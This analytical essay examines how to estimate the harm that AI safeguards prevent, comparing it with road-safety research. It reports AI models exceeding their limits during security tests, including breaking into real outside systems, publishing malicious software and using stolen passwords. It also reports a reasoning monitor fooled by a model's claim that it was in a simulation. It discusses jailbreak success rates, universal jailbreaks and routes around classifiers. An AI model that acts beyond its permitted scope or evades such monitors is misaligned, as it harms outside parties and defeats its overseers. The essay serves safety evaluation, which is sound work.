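
| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
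|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, checking requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap first check, then a fuller one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The 0.05% figure for the final system comes from a shadow deployment on live traffic that ran for a month from December 1, 2025. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally scores real requests without acting on them, so 0.05% is probably the share it would have refused.

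Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with 0.38% for the first version, an apparent drop of nearly seven-eighths, but the two numbers aren't quite comparable. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over the same model with no classifiers. It amounted to about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. In the table's fairer comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two designs in between had even lower refusal rates.

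These rates, like any count of firings, give a rough upper limit on the harm averted but almost no other information about it. A lower refusal rate benefits harmless users, but the rate would also fall if the classifier missed more harmful requests.

The hours of testing come closer to what a safety case needs. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. A vulnerability was high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight.

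It is not obvious how to turn this into the evasion time that AISI's model uses. The one successful method took 30 hours to find. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks, so an extra 30 hours would slow novices but stop few of them. But the testers as a group spent 1,736 hours per success, or more than 40 full working weeks, and few novices would persist that long. The right figure for a typical novice is probably much nearer 1,736 hours than 30, until somebody shares a working method. After that, everyone else can evade the safeguard in almost no time until the developer fixes the weakness.

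Finding only one vulnerability also doesn't show that the final system is harder to beat than the older one. At the older design's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would find one or none by chance about one time in eight.

Failure to find a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds. No participant in the paid programme testing the third design in the table found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this design, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

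Something similar happened with the first version. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of testing, and Anthropic then opened an improved version, which refused fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week. It held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that breaking the demonstration system was easier than real misuse would be, because participants could check their answers with an automatic grader and the company didn't fix weaknesses as they appeared.

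In earlier work, Anthropic also ran 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts against the model with and without the safeguard classifiers. The classifiers reduced the success rate of these prompts from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of about 95%.

A person can try more than once, though. If each new prompt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, someone who tried 16 would succeed at least once about half the time. Without classifiers, the same person would almost certainly succeed. The classifiers would therefore stop only about half of the people who tried 16 prompts, unless bans or the effort involved made people quit sooner.

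### Low risk because of safeguards, or because of weak models

A safety case can correctly conclude that risk is low even when the safeguards did little to reduce it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. The main safeguards are monitors and restrictions on what the models can do inside the company. The report makes separate claims about whether the models could do serious damage covertly, whether they are misaligned, and whether Anthropic's measures would limit the harm if they were. It rates those measures as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is pervasive and Anthropic doesn't know about it.

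METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

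As a made-up example of why this matters for prevented harm, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try, and a 70% chance that the safeguards would stop it.

| | Model probably too weak (1% chance it is capable) | Stronger model (50% chance it is capable) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without safeguards | 0.10% | 5.0% |
| Risk with safeguards | 0.03% | 1.5% |
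| Risk prevented | 0.07 points | 3.5 points |

If the developer's limit is 0.2%, the weaker model meets it with no safeguards at all. We would also learn almost nothing about the safeguards from a year without a catastrophe, because the chance of such a year is 99.97% with them and 99.90% without them. With the stronger model, the same safeguards prevent fifty times as much risk, but the developer misses its limit by a wide margin.

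A developer who took the quiet year as proof that its monitors worked would therefore be badly prepared for the next model. AISI separates arguments that rely on safeguards from inability cases, which claim that a model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. If METR is right, the case for Anthropic's July models is closer to an inability case, and the safeguards account for only a small part of the lack of harm.

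METR had reached a similar view of an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim from February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do such work in key fields. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

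### Relying on the developer's own account

Anthropic's public report left out some examples that METR could read. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone working from the public version would have overestimated the monitors, however carefully they read it.

Anthropic may have had good reason to leave the examples out, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Evidence of how a safeguard fails is often unsafe to publish, unlike most evidence that it works. If other developers reasonably withhold evidence of failures too, their public estimates of prevented harm will tend to be too high, even when everything in them is true.

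Outside reviewers also find ordinary mistakes. The February report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey.

Even the number of known incidents can be too low. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed some relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, before METR had reviewed anything, and discovered a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

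Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The first results, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), include conclusions about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could say that the redactions had happened and which of its conclusions they affected. Relying on METR is an improvement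 over relying on Anthropic, but the public still has to take the conclusions on trust.

Reviewers and developers can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A limit set in advance protects against changing the standard later only if it is clear how to measure whether a model has crossed it.

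Bounding the remaining risk is harder for misalignment than for misuse. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that others could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A developer can pay people to attack a classifier and count the hours they spend, but it has no equally direct test for a model that might behave well only because it has learned what the tests look like. Clymer and colleagues also need to rule this out, and do so partly by arguing that a misaligned model would have little reason to help novices in particular.

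### Choosing which safeguard to keep

Critics of safety cases object that a bound doesn't help a developer manage its safeguards. Suppose two developers each expect 0.4 harms a year and have a limit of 1. Without safeguards, the first would expect 0.5 harms and the second 40. Their safety cases have the same conclusion, but the first developer could switch off all its safeguards and stay within its limit, while the second would have 40 times the harm its limit allows. Neither can use the bound to work out which safeguard to improve, or whether the false alarms are worth it. The bound also gives a developer already below the limit no reason to go further, even if an easy improvement would halve the remaining harm.

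Defenders reply that the developer can remove safeguards one at a time in testing. In the invented example with 40 novices, evading all the safeguards takes as long as the work itself. Suppose that without account bans it takes 80% as long as the work, and without the classifier only 25%. In ten weeks a novice then gets through about 5.6 weeks of work without bans, or 8 weeks without the classifier. If those amounts of work give success rates of 1.3% and 3%, the results are:

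| | Successes per year | Added by the AI | Within the limit of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Without account bans | 0.52 | 0.32 | No |
| Without the classifier | 1.20 | 1.00 | No |

The developer needs both safeguards to stay within its limit, but the classifier matters much more. This is a good answer to the objection, though it concedes part of the original claim, because the 0.12 extra successes without bans and the 0.80 without the classifier are estimates of the harm each safeguard prevents. Each estimate removes one safeguard while the other stays in place, so the two don't add up to the total harm prevented.

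Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic have done something like this with parts of a classifier, comparing several combinations on about 7,000 exchanges recorded in earlier testing. One component was a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and takes the main model's internal activity as input instead of its text. Pairing the probe with a small ordinary classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two ordinary classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes. The researchers didn't have to estimate any harm to learn which parts to combine.

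A limitation of recorded exchanges is that the people in them were trying to beat a different system. Someone facing a model with one safeguard missing would look for the gap, so a proper test needs new testers for each safeguard removed. At 1,736 hours a round, a developer with five safeguards would need about 8,700 hours to test removing each one, before trying any pairs. The results might still be unclear. If removing a safeguard doubled the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, a round like Anthropic's last one would be expected to produce two instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

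## Can an AI lab observe what happens without the safeguard?

Paid testers can show how long it takes to exploit a missing safeguard, but not how many real users would have exploited it or what harm would have followed. To learn that from field data, as road-safety researchers do, a developer needs a group of users without the safeguard and a record of the harm that users with and without it caused.

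Critics of field comparison say that an AI developer has neither an unprotected group to compare against nor a good view of the harm. When carmakers introduce a new safety device, older cars without it stay on the road for years and provide the comparison. A developer can switch on a classifier for every user at once, which leaves nobody unprotected. The developer also tends not to see the harm, since someone who gets instructions for making a poison won't tell the developer whether they worked.

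Supporters reply that a developer has far more control over its traffic than a carmaker has over the roads, so it can create a comparison group whenever it likes. Even with that group, the developer would still lack a record of the harm that followed.

How much the missing record matters depends on where the harm happens. The critics are mostly right about harm that begins after the log ends, but mostly wrong about harm that can be detected from the log. If an AI agent deletes a database, the log records the deletion. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote, anyone can check the answer. But if a user acts on an answer elsewhere, the log ends before the harm begins.

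### What road-safety researchers have to work with

Most of the data behind the road-safety studies has some AI equivalent.

| Road-safety data | Nearest AI equivalent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Police crash reports | Public incident databases and developers' reports on misuse | Most harms never get in |
| Each vehicle's equipment | Logs of which safeguards ran on each request | Usually only the developer has them |
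| Miles driven | Conversations, requests or agent runs | Outsiders rarely get figures by type of use |
| Compulsory crash reports for driverless cars | Laws that require reports of serious AI incidents | They cover only very grave events |
| Rival carmakers' pooled records (PARTS) | Threat-sharing between AI companies | Companies share warnings, not harm rates |

The developer has better data than the carmakers in PARTS on exposure and equipment, but much worse data on harm. It can count every conversation and look up which classifiers ran, whereas the carmakers had to collect odometer readings from dealers. After a crash, investigators can usually identify the car and find out which devices it left the factory with. A fraud victim usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the email, let alone which chatbot or whether a classifier was running.

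Public collections such as the AI Incident Database show what kinds of harm occur, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because their entries depend heavily on what journalists cover. Policy researchers have proposed copying the system for side effects of medicines, in which doctors and patients report suspected harm to a regulator without having to prove the cause. That would catch more cases. But reports of side effects tend to rise with publicity, and the regulator often doesn't know how many people took the drug. AI reports would probably have both problems.

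California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) already requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. Driverless-car companies, by contrast, have to report even minor contact, which is why Waymo has enough events to calculate rates.

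A duty to report also helps only if somebody knows the harm happened. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests. When the company published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. A database that relied on victims' reports would have missed both incidents.

Outsiders also lack the data to calculate the rate of these break-ins for any particular model. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, but according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the company had not fully answered which period, models and types of test those runs covered.

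The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where several leading developers share information about threats and weaknesses, is probably the closest thing AI labs have to PARTS. To match PARTS, its members would have to give a neutral party their exposure figures, their safeguards' settings and whatever they know about outcomes. They have commercial reasons not to, but carmakers shared their data despite similar reasons. Privacy is a harder problem, because conversations reveal much more about a person than a list of a car's equipment does.

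### Withholding a safeguard at random

The most direct way to create an unprotected group is a holdout, in which the developer withholds the safeguard from a randomly chosen share of traffic. Because the choice is random, the two groups should differ only in whether they have the safeguard, so the developer doesn't need double-pair comparison or any other correction for cautious people choosing protection.

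Suppose a developer with 1,000,000 accounts introduces a classifier against scams and leaves it off for a random 50,000. Over a year, the developer confirms 10 scams from the held-out accounts and 76 from the other 950,000. That is 20 per 100,000 accounts without the classifier and 8 with it, so the classifier is an estimated 60% effective. It prevented about 114 scams among the protected accounts (950,000 × 12 / 100,000). Leaving it off for the other accounts allowed about 6 scams that it would have stopped. Because the smaller group had only 10 scams, the classifier's effectiveness could be roughly 15% to 80%.

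The developer should assign whole accounts to the holdout, not single conversations. Otherwise a scammer whose request the classifier blocks can ask again until a request is assigned to the unprotected group. Even if whole accounts are assigned, scammers may open new ones until they get one in the holdout. The holdout would then contain more than its share of scammers, and the classifier would look more effective than it is.

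A holdout also doesn't measure deterrence. If scammers stay away because they have heard that the developer blocks scams, they are absent from both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't capture the harm they would have done. To measure deterrence, the developer would have to tell people that some accounts have no protection, which would encourage scammers to look for those accounts.

### Introducing it in stages

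In a staggered rollout, some users get a new safeguard earlier than others, perhaps by country or by type of customer. The developer compares how harm changes in each group:

*harm prevented = fall in the group that has the safeguard − fall in the group still waiting for it*

Suppose confirmed scams fall from 50 to 20 per million conversations in the countries that get the classifier, and from 50 to 40 in the countries still waiting for it. Something else must account for 10 of the first group's drop of 30, so the classifier prevented 20 scams per million conversations. Without it the rate would have been 40, so it is 50% effective. A before-and-after comparison would have given 60%.

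This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption could easily fail unless every country gets other changes at the same time, because AI companies release new models every few weeks and update other safeguards in between. Scammers can also move between countries. If 5 scams per million shift from the protected countries to the others, the rate with the classifier falls by 5 and the rate without it rises by 5. The comparison then counts 10 scams per million as prevented, although the classifier prevented none of them. Choosing the order of the countries at random makes other differences less likely to explain the result, but it doesn't stop scammers from moving.

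Developers already make changes that would suit this design. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model to fire on many fewer harmless requests, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful ones. The company could have given the new version to a random half of accounts for the first month, then compared what people did with the newly permitted answers to what similar people did after a refusal. This test would not have removed any protection the company meant to keep.

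### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

A classifier usually gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a request that scores 0.79 goes through and one that scores 0.81 doesn't, although the two are probably almost equally dangerous. Researchers can therefore compare what happens after requests just below and just above the threshold. A sudden change in outcomes there is evidence of the safeguard's effect, because the requests change only gradually. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and it doesn't require the developer to withhold the safeguard.

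Facebook provides the best-known demonstration on an online platform. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million comments that an automated system had scored for breaking the site's rules. Crossing a threshold made it more likely that the system would delete or hide a comment but didn't guarantee it, so the researchers had to adjust for that:

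*effect of deletion = jump in later rule-breaking ÷ jump in the chance of deletion*

For example, if crossing the line raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later rule-breaking by 2 comments per 100, each deletion would have prevented 0.04 rule-breaking comments.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, including by other people in the thread. The effect on the commenter's own rule-breaking lasted longer than the effect on how much they commented, which suggests that they mostly stayed and behaved better. Hiding comments instead of deleting them had small effects that could have been due to chance. Counting how often comments were deleted or hidden would not have shown this difference.

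This worked because the harm, another bad comment, appears on the same platform and the same system scores it. An AI developer could copy the study closely by counting how many harmful requests an account makes after a borderline block. But that would measure attempts rather than harm, and a drop might only mean that the user had gone elsewhere.

The result also applies only near the threshold. Requests that score 0.80 are the hardest to classify, and they probably include a lot of chemistry homework. If blocking them turns out to prevent little harm, the developer has a good reason to raise the threshold slightly, but almost no evidence about requests that score 0.99. The comparison also fails if people can work out their scores, because determined users will reword a request until it scores just below the threshold, and the two sides will no longer be alike. And if the developer uses the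 same threshold to decide whom to ban, nobody can separate the effects of blocking and banning.

### Running the safeguard silently

A developer can also let a classifier score live requests without blocking any, then follow what happens to the ones it would have blocked. This measures the rate of harm without the safeguard, which is normally unknown, for exactly the cases in which the safeguard would have fired. It also reveals false alarms, because the harmless conversations continue and the developer can see how they end.

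Anthropic ran its newest weapons classifier this way for a month, as described earlier, to find out how often it would refuse requests. Following outcomes would be a much bigger step, because the developer would be watching conversations its own classifier had marked as dangerous and letting them continue. Even then, it would learn only what harm users did without a block, not how many would have found another route if blocked.

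Silent running combines well with a holdout. In the scam example, the classifier could score both groups but act in only one. The developer would then compare only the accounts the classifier flagged in each group. Conversations the classifier wouldn't have acted on turn out the same in both groups, apart from chance, so excluding them removes a lot of noise and loses very little information.

No AI developer seems to have published a holdout or staggered rollout that measures how much harm a safeguard prevents. Some may have run them privately, since software companies routinely test new features on a random share of users. One reason not to publish may be that the developer would be admitting it had left some people unprotected.

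### Finding a control event

An AI developer needs a control event less than road-safety researchers do, because it can count conversations. But the total number of conversations is a poor measure of exposure when only a small fraction could lead to the harm. For a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, the number of ordinary biology questions might be a better measure.

But the classifier may affect those questions too. At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier fired on many harmless requests, and some of the biologists it refused presumably stopped asking. Suppose that harmful requests fell by 60% and harmless biology questions, the control, fell by 20%. Relative to the control, harmful requests fell by only 50% (0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5), so the classifier would look less effective than it was. The correction is the same as for emergency braking, but it requires knowing how much of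 the 20% drop the classifier caused.

A safer choice would be to measure something the same people do that the classifier doesn't screen. A company with business customers might count the employees at biology firms who log in each day, although fewer would log in if the classifier annoyed them enough.

Control events may be more useful to outsiders, who can't count conversations. Someone with a public incident database could compare reports of scams that used a particular chatbot with reports of a problem the scam safeguard can't affect, such as the chatbot inventing legal citations. Both numbers should rise as more people use the chatbot and as journalists pay it more attention. If scam reports fell by half relative to the others after the developer introduced a scam classifier, that would be modest evidence that the classifier worked. The evidence would not be stronger because lawyers and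 scammers may adopt the chatbot at different speeds, and because courts and banks uncover such cases in very different ways.

### When safeguards were missing in practice

Developers have sometimes run models without their usual safeguards, by accident or for testing. These episodes are natural experiments, meaning comparisons that nobody designed as experiments.

| | What was missing | Amount of activity | Harm found |
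|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured security tests | Classifiers (deliberately) and isolation from the internet (by accident) | 141,006 runs | Break-ins in 6 runs |
| AISI's security test | Classifiers and isolation (both deliberately) | 43 runs | Unsanctioned actions in 9 runs |
| Contractors' conversations | Biology classifiers (by accident) | About 133 million exchanges | No clear misuse |
| Voting questions | Possibly some of Claude's safeguards | Part of a study of seven AI products | About the same with and without, according to the testers |

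In a set of tests, Anthropic asked its models to break into an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used passwords from one of those systems to get into a security firm's database.

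Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. (The fourth incident, found later, added a seventh run.) Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, nearly 5,000 times the rate of one in 23,500. Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the situation with no solution inside the permitted network, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

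The rates differ so much mainly because the exposure differs. The 141,006 runs are all those in which Anthropic believed a model could have obtained internet access. They probably include many in which the model solved the exercise, or gave up, without trying the connection. They also cover several models, while AISI tested one. In the simulated copy, every run forced the model to choose between failing and going outside. A developer that wants the harm rate without a safeguard has to decide which of these situations resembles the use it is worried about, because a rate per run depends on which runs are counted.

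The episode is quite good evidence about isolation. If a test machine has no route to the internet, a model on it can't break into outside systems, so working isolation would have prevented practically all of this harm. The episode is much weaker evidence about the classifiers, because they were off in every run and there were no runs with them on to compare against.

Anthropic filled that gap by running its safeguards on the transcripts afterwards. In July it said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. By September it had found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifiers that check an agent's actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the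 model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

A result of three blocked out of three is statistically compatible with a true block rate as low as about 30%. It may also be the wrong test, because the models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack. A classifier that blocks cyberattacks might have stopped the exercise whether or not the target was real. That would have prevented the harm, but it doesn't show that the classifier can recognise an agent going out of bounds during permitted work.

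The episode does show that a developer can build a record of harms long after they happen, if they appear in its own logs. Anthropic's wider search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents again. Checking whether a search finds known cases is a useful test, but it can't show how many unknown cases the search missed.

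The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biology classifiers for about 50,000 contractors whom outside firms had hired to talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The setting also stopped the system from recording flagged conversations, so nobody noticed.

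This has strengths as an experiment because nobody chose these people for being dangerous or safe, and they presumably didn't know that the filters were off. If the classifiers had refused 0.05% of the exchanges, the newest version's rate on ordinary traffic, they would have fired about 66,500 times. Anthropic later had a model read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff found no clear misuse in those they read. On this evidence, the classifiers would have prevented little or no harm in this group, even if they had fired tens of thousands of times.

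But people doing paid work under their own names do not represent the public well. Even if they did, finding no misuse among 50,000 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 17,000, or about 6,000 people in a user base of 100 million.

The review could also have missed a contractor with bad intentions. Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors hired to attack the model. Staff read all of the other 62, but only 30 of the contractors' 378. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes that a person with bad intentions could probably have been hired for that job. If one was, and only one flagged transcript revealed those intentions, there was about a 92% chance that nobody on the staff read it.

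The accident affects estimates of effectiveness as well. Tests measure a classifier while it is running, but harm depends on how often it runs:

*effectiveness in practice = share of harmful attempts that the safeguard covers × effectiveness when running*

A classifier that runs on 90% of harmful attempts and stops 95% of those is about 86% effective. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects that people who claim to have got past the classifiers may often have found a route where none were running. If so, the classifiers cover a smaller share of harmful attempts than of ordinary traffic, because people making harmful attempts look for unprotected routes.

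In November 2026, the US broadcaster NPR reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Part of the evidence came from a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products (Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives the results for October. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude was wrong about a third of the time.

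Anthropic objected that the testers had done some of the work through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API with its answers on the web and found them similar.

If both statements are true, the missing safeguards made little difference to these errors, which wouldn't be surprising. One measure Anthropic described was an update to Claude's default instructions on Anthropic's website, meant to improve answers to people who ask whom to vote for. Such instructions may do nothing to correct a wrong registration deadline. Web search probably matters more for deadlines, and Anthropic reports that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of its own test questions about the midterms. The nonprofit counted more than 1.5 million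 citations across the seven products, so search was probably working in much of the study.

"Comparable" is also too imprecise to rule out a real effect. If the testers had asked Claude 100 questions with the safeguard and 100 without it, and found a third of the answers wrong both times, they could easily have missed the effect of a safeguard that cut errors from 33% to 22%. They would have needed about 250 questions each way to detect it reliably.

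Meta raised the same objection to an earlier test, but the comparison had the opposite result. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes a Meta representative as saying that the tested model, Llama 2, was for developers, and that most answers from the public product, Meta AI, directed people to official sources. In each dispute, the comparison favored the party that ran it. Publishing both sets of answers to the same questions would settle most of these arguments, and it would be easy because the harm can be judged from the answers without misleading any real voters.

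### When a developer may withhold a safeguard

Doctors accept that a trial may withhold a treatment when experts are genuinely unsure whether it works, the patients consent, and someone will stop the trial if one group does clearly worse. Chatbot users can perhaps consent to a trial that withholds a safeguard by agreeing to the terms of service, but the people those users might defraud or attack can't.

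A holdout is therefore easiest to defend when the harm is small, the developer can reverse or compensate for it, and it falls mainly on the user. A filter for rude replies would qualify. So would a monitor that asks for confirmation before an agent overwrites a file, if the developer keeps a backup. The scam classifier is a harder case because strangers lose the money, but a developer that doesn't know whether the classifier works could run a small, short holdout and repay the victims it finds. The harm from a wrong voting deadline can't be reversed, even if the error looks minor, because the voter can't vote after the election.

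For the most serious harms, a holdout is indefensible and would also fail as an experiment. The classifier in the earlier worked estimate prevents 0.8 harms a year. If each harm were an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, withholding the classifier from a random 1% of users would cause an expected 0.008 epidemics and 800 deaths a year. The developer would have less than a 1% chance of seeing an extra epidemic in that year, so it would almost certainly learn nothing.

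Removing a safeguard can cause harm even in a test. Anthropic and AISI both switched off safeguards for a legitimate reason, to see what the models could do, and outsiders were still harmed. Anthropic now acknowledges that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

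A developer that can't withhold protection can still randomise who gets a new safeguard first. Everyone keeps the existing safeguards, and a random half of accounts gets the new one a few weeks early. If the developer needed those weeks anyway to check that the new safeguard runs properly, nobody is worse off than under an ordinary launch. The difference in harm between the two halves is an estimate of how much the new safeguard prevents beyond what the existing ones already do.

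A lab can also observe what happens without human review when it has too few reviewers to check every flagged account. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 accounts a week and reviewers have time for 500. They should take the most alarming accounts first, but hundreds of the accounts below those will have nearly equal scores. If the lab picks among these at random, it can fairly compare reviewed accounts with unreviewed ones while still doing as many reviews as its staff have time for.

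For weapons classifiers, even these methods would record few or no harms, because so few people attempt them. The developer can still replay blocked requests, pay volunteers to attempt harmless versions of the task, and search its logs thoroughly whenever it finds that a safeguard has been off.

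## What people do when a safeguard stops them

A developer can find out from its logs which requests it blocked, but the effect of a block also depends on what the person does next. People who defend safeguards often count each blocked attempt as harm averted. Sceptics say that the person goes elsewhere, so the block only changes which tool they use. The two sides disagree about one part of a formula:

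*harm prevented per block = harm expected by the blocked route − (chance of switching × harm expected by the next route)*

Defenders of the safeguard put the chance that a person it stops will try another route at 0, while sceptics put it at 1 and assume that the other route works just as well.

This problem doesn't usually arise in car crashes, because keeping a driver's head off the steering wheel with an airbag doesn't prompt another attempt to injure the driver. But the driver may drive differently because the car has an airbag.

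### Whether protected drivers take more risks

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to protection by taking more risks, because someone who is less likely to die in a crash has less to lose by speeding. Engineering studies at the time implied that US road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the safety devices that regulators had recently made compulsory. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the rules, using factors such as income, alcohol and the share of young drivers, and projected it forward to 1972. Actual deaths were about as high as the model predicted they would be without the rules, so he concluded that riskier driving had cancelled virtually the whole benefit. In the yearly national figures, fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, as we would expect if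 protected drivers were less careful. Comparisons between states didn't show that pattern.

The conclusion depends on the projection. If something outside the model pushed deaths up in the late 1960s, the calculation would attribute those deaths to drivers' reactions to the devices. Most Americans also weren't wearing their seat belts in those years, so the engineering studies may have overestimated the devices' benefit.

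People would have to change their behaviour a great deal to fully offset a safeguard's benefit. In Kahane's example, seat belts cut drivers' deaths in certain frontal crashes by 42%. Belted drivers would have to get into 72% more of those crashes to cancel that reduction (1 / 0.58 = 1.72).

Later studies mostly found much less than this. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used differences in when US states passed belt laws. They found that wearing belts lowered total deaths, with no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But the benefit was smaller than NHTSA had assumed. More careless driving may have offset part of it, or the most reckless drivers may have been the last to buckle up.

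The evidence of adaptation to antilock brakes is better. In a Munich taxi fleet in the 1980s, cars with them crashed about as often as cars without them, and the drivers of cars with them drove more aggressively. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) found that Oslo taxis with antilock brakes followed the car ahead more closely, but found no such effect for airbags. The difference makes sense because a driver can feel antilock brakes working in a hard stop, while an airbag does nothing until a crash. Adaptation may partly explain why antilock brakes prevented crashes but not deaths.

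Some of the methods described earlier can't detect this kind of response. Double-pair comparison starts from crashes that have already happened, so it leaves out any extra crashes that belts cause. Kahane's method would even count some of them as successes. It calculates lives saved from the number of deaths that occurred, so if extra crashes cause more deaths, its estimate of lives saved goes up.

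The closest AI equivalent is probably a user who relies on a monitor and so stops reading an agent's commands before approving them. Replaying the runs that the monitor halted wouldn't reveal this change in behavior. The developer would have to compare the total harm agents do with and without the monitor, including harm the monitor missed.

### Where blocked users go

Someone whom an AI safeguard blocks has several alternatives, and the developer can observe only some of them.

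| Route | Extra effort | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reword or resend the request | Seconds | The same developer |
| Open a second account | Minutes, or longer with identity checks | The same developer, if it can link the accounts |
| Use a rival company's model | Minutes | The rival |
| Run an open-weight model | Minutes to days, depending on skill and equipment | Possibly nobody |
| Search the web or ask another person | Varies | The search company or the other person |

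Public chat logs give some evidence about the first route. Models refuse partly at random, so the same prompt can be answered in one conversation and refused in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment on 15 models, comparing how often users sent another message in the same conversation after nearly identical prompts were answered or refused. Kireyev could measure the effect precisely for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

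A simple comparison would have exaggerated how much refusals discourage users from continuing, because people who send risky prompts often stop early anyway. For one model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference fell to 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

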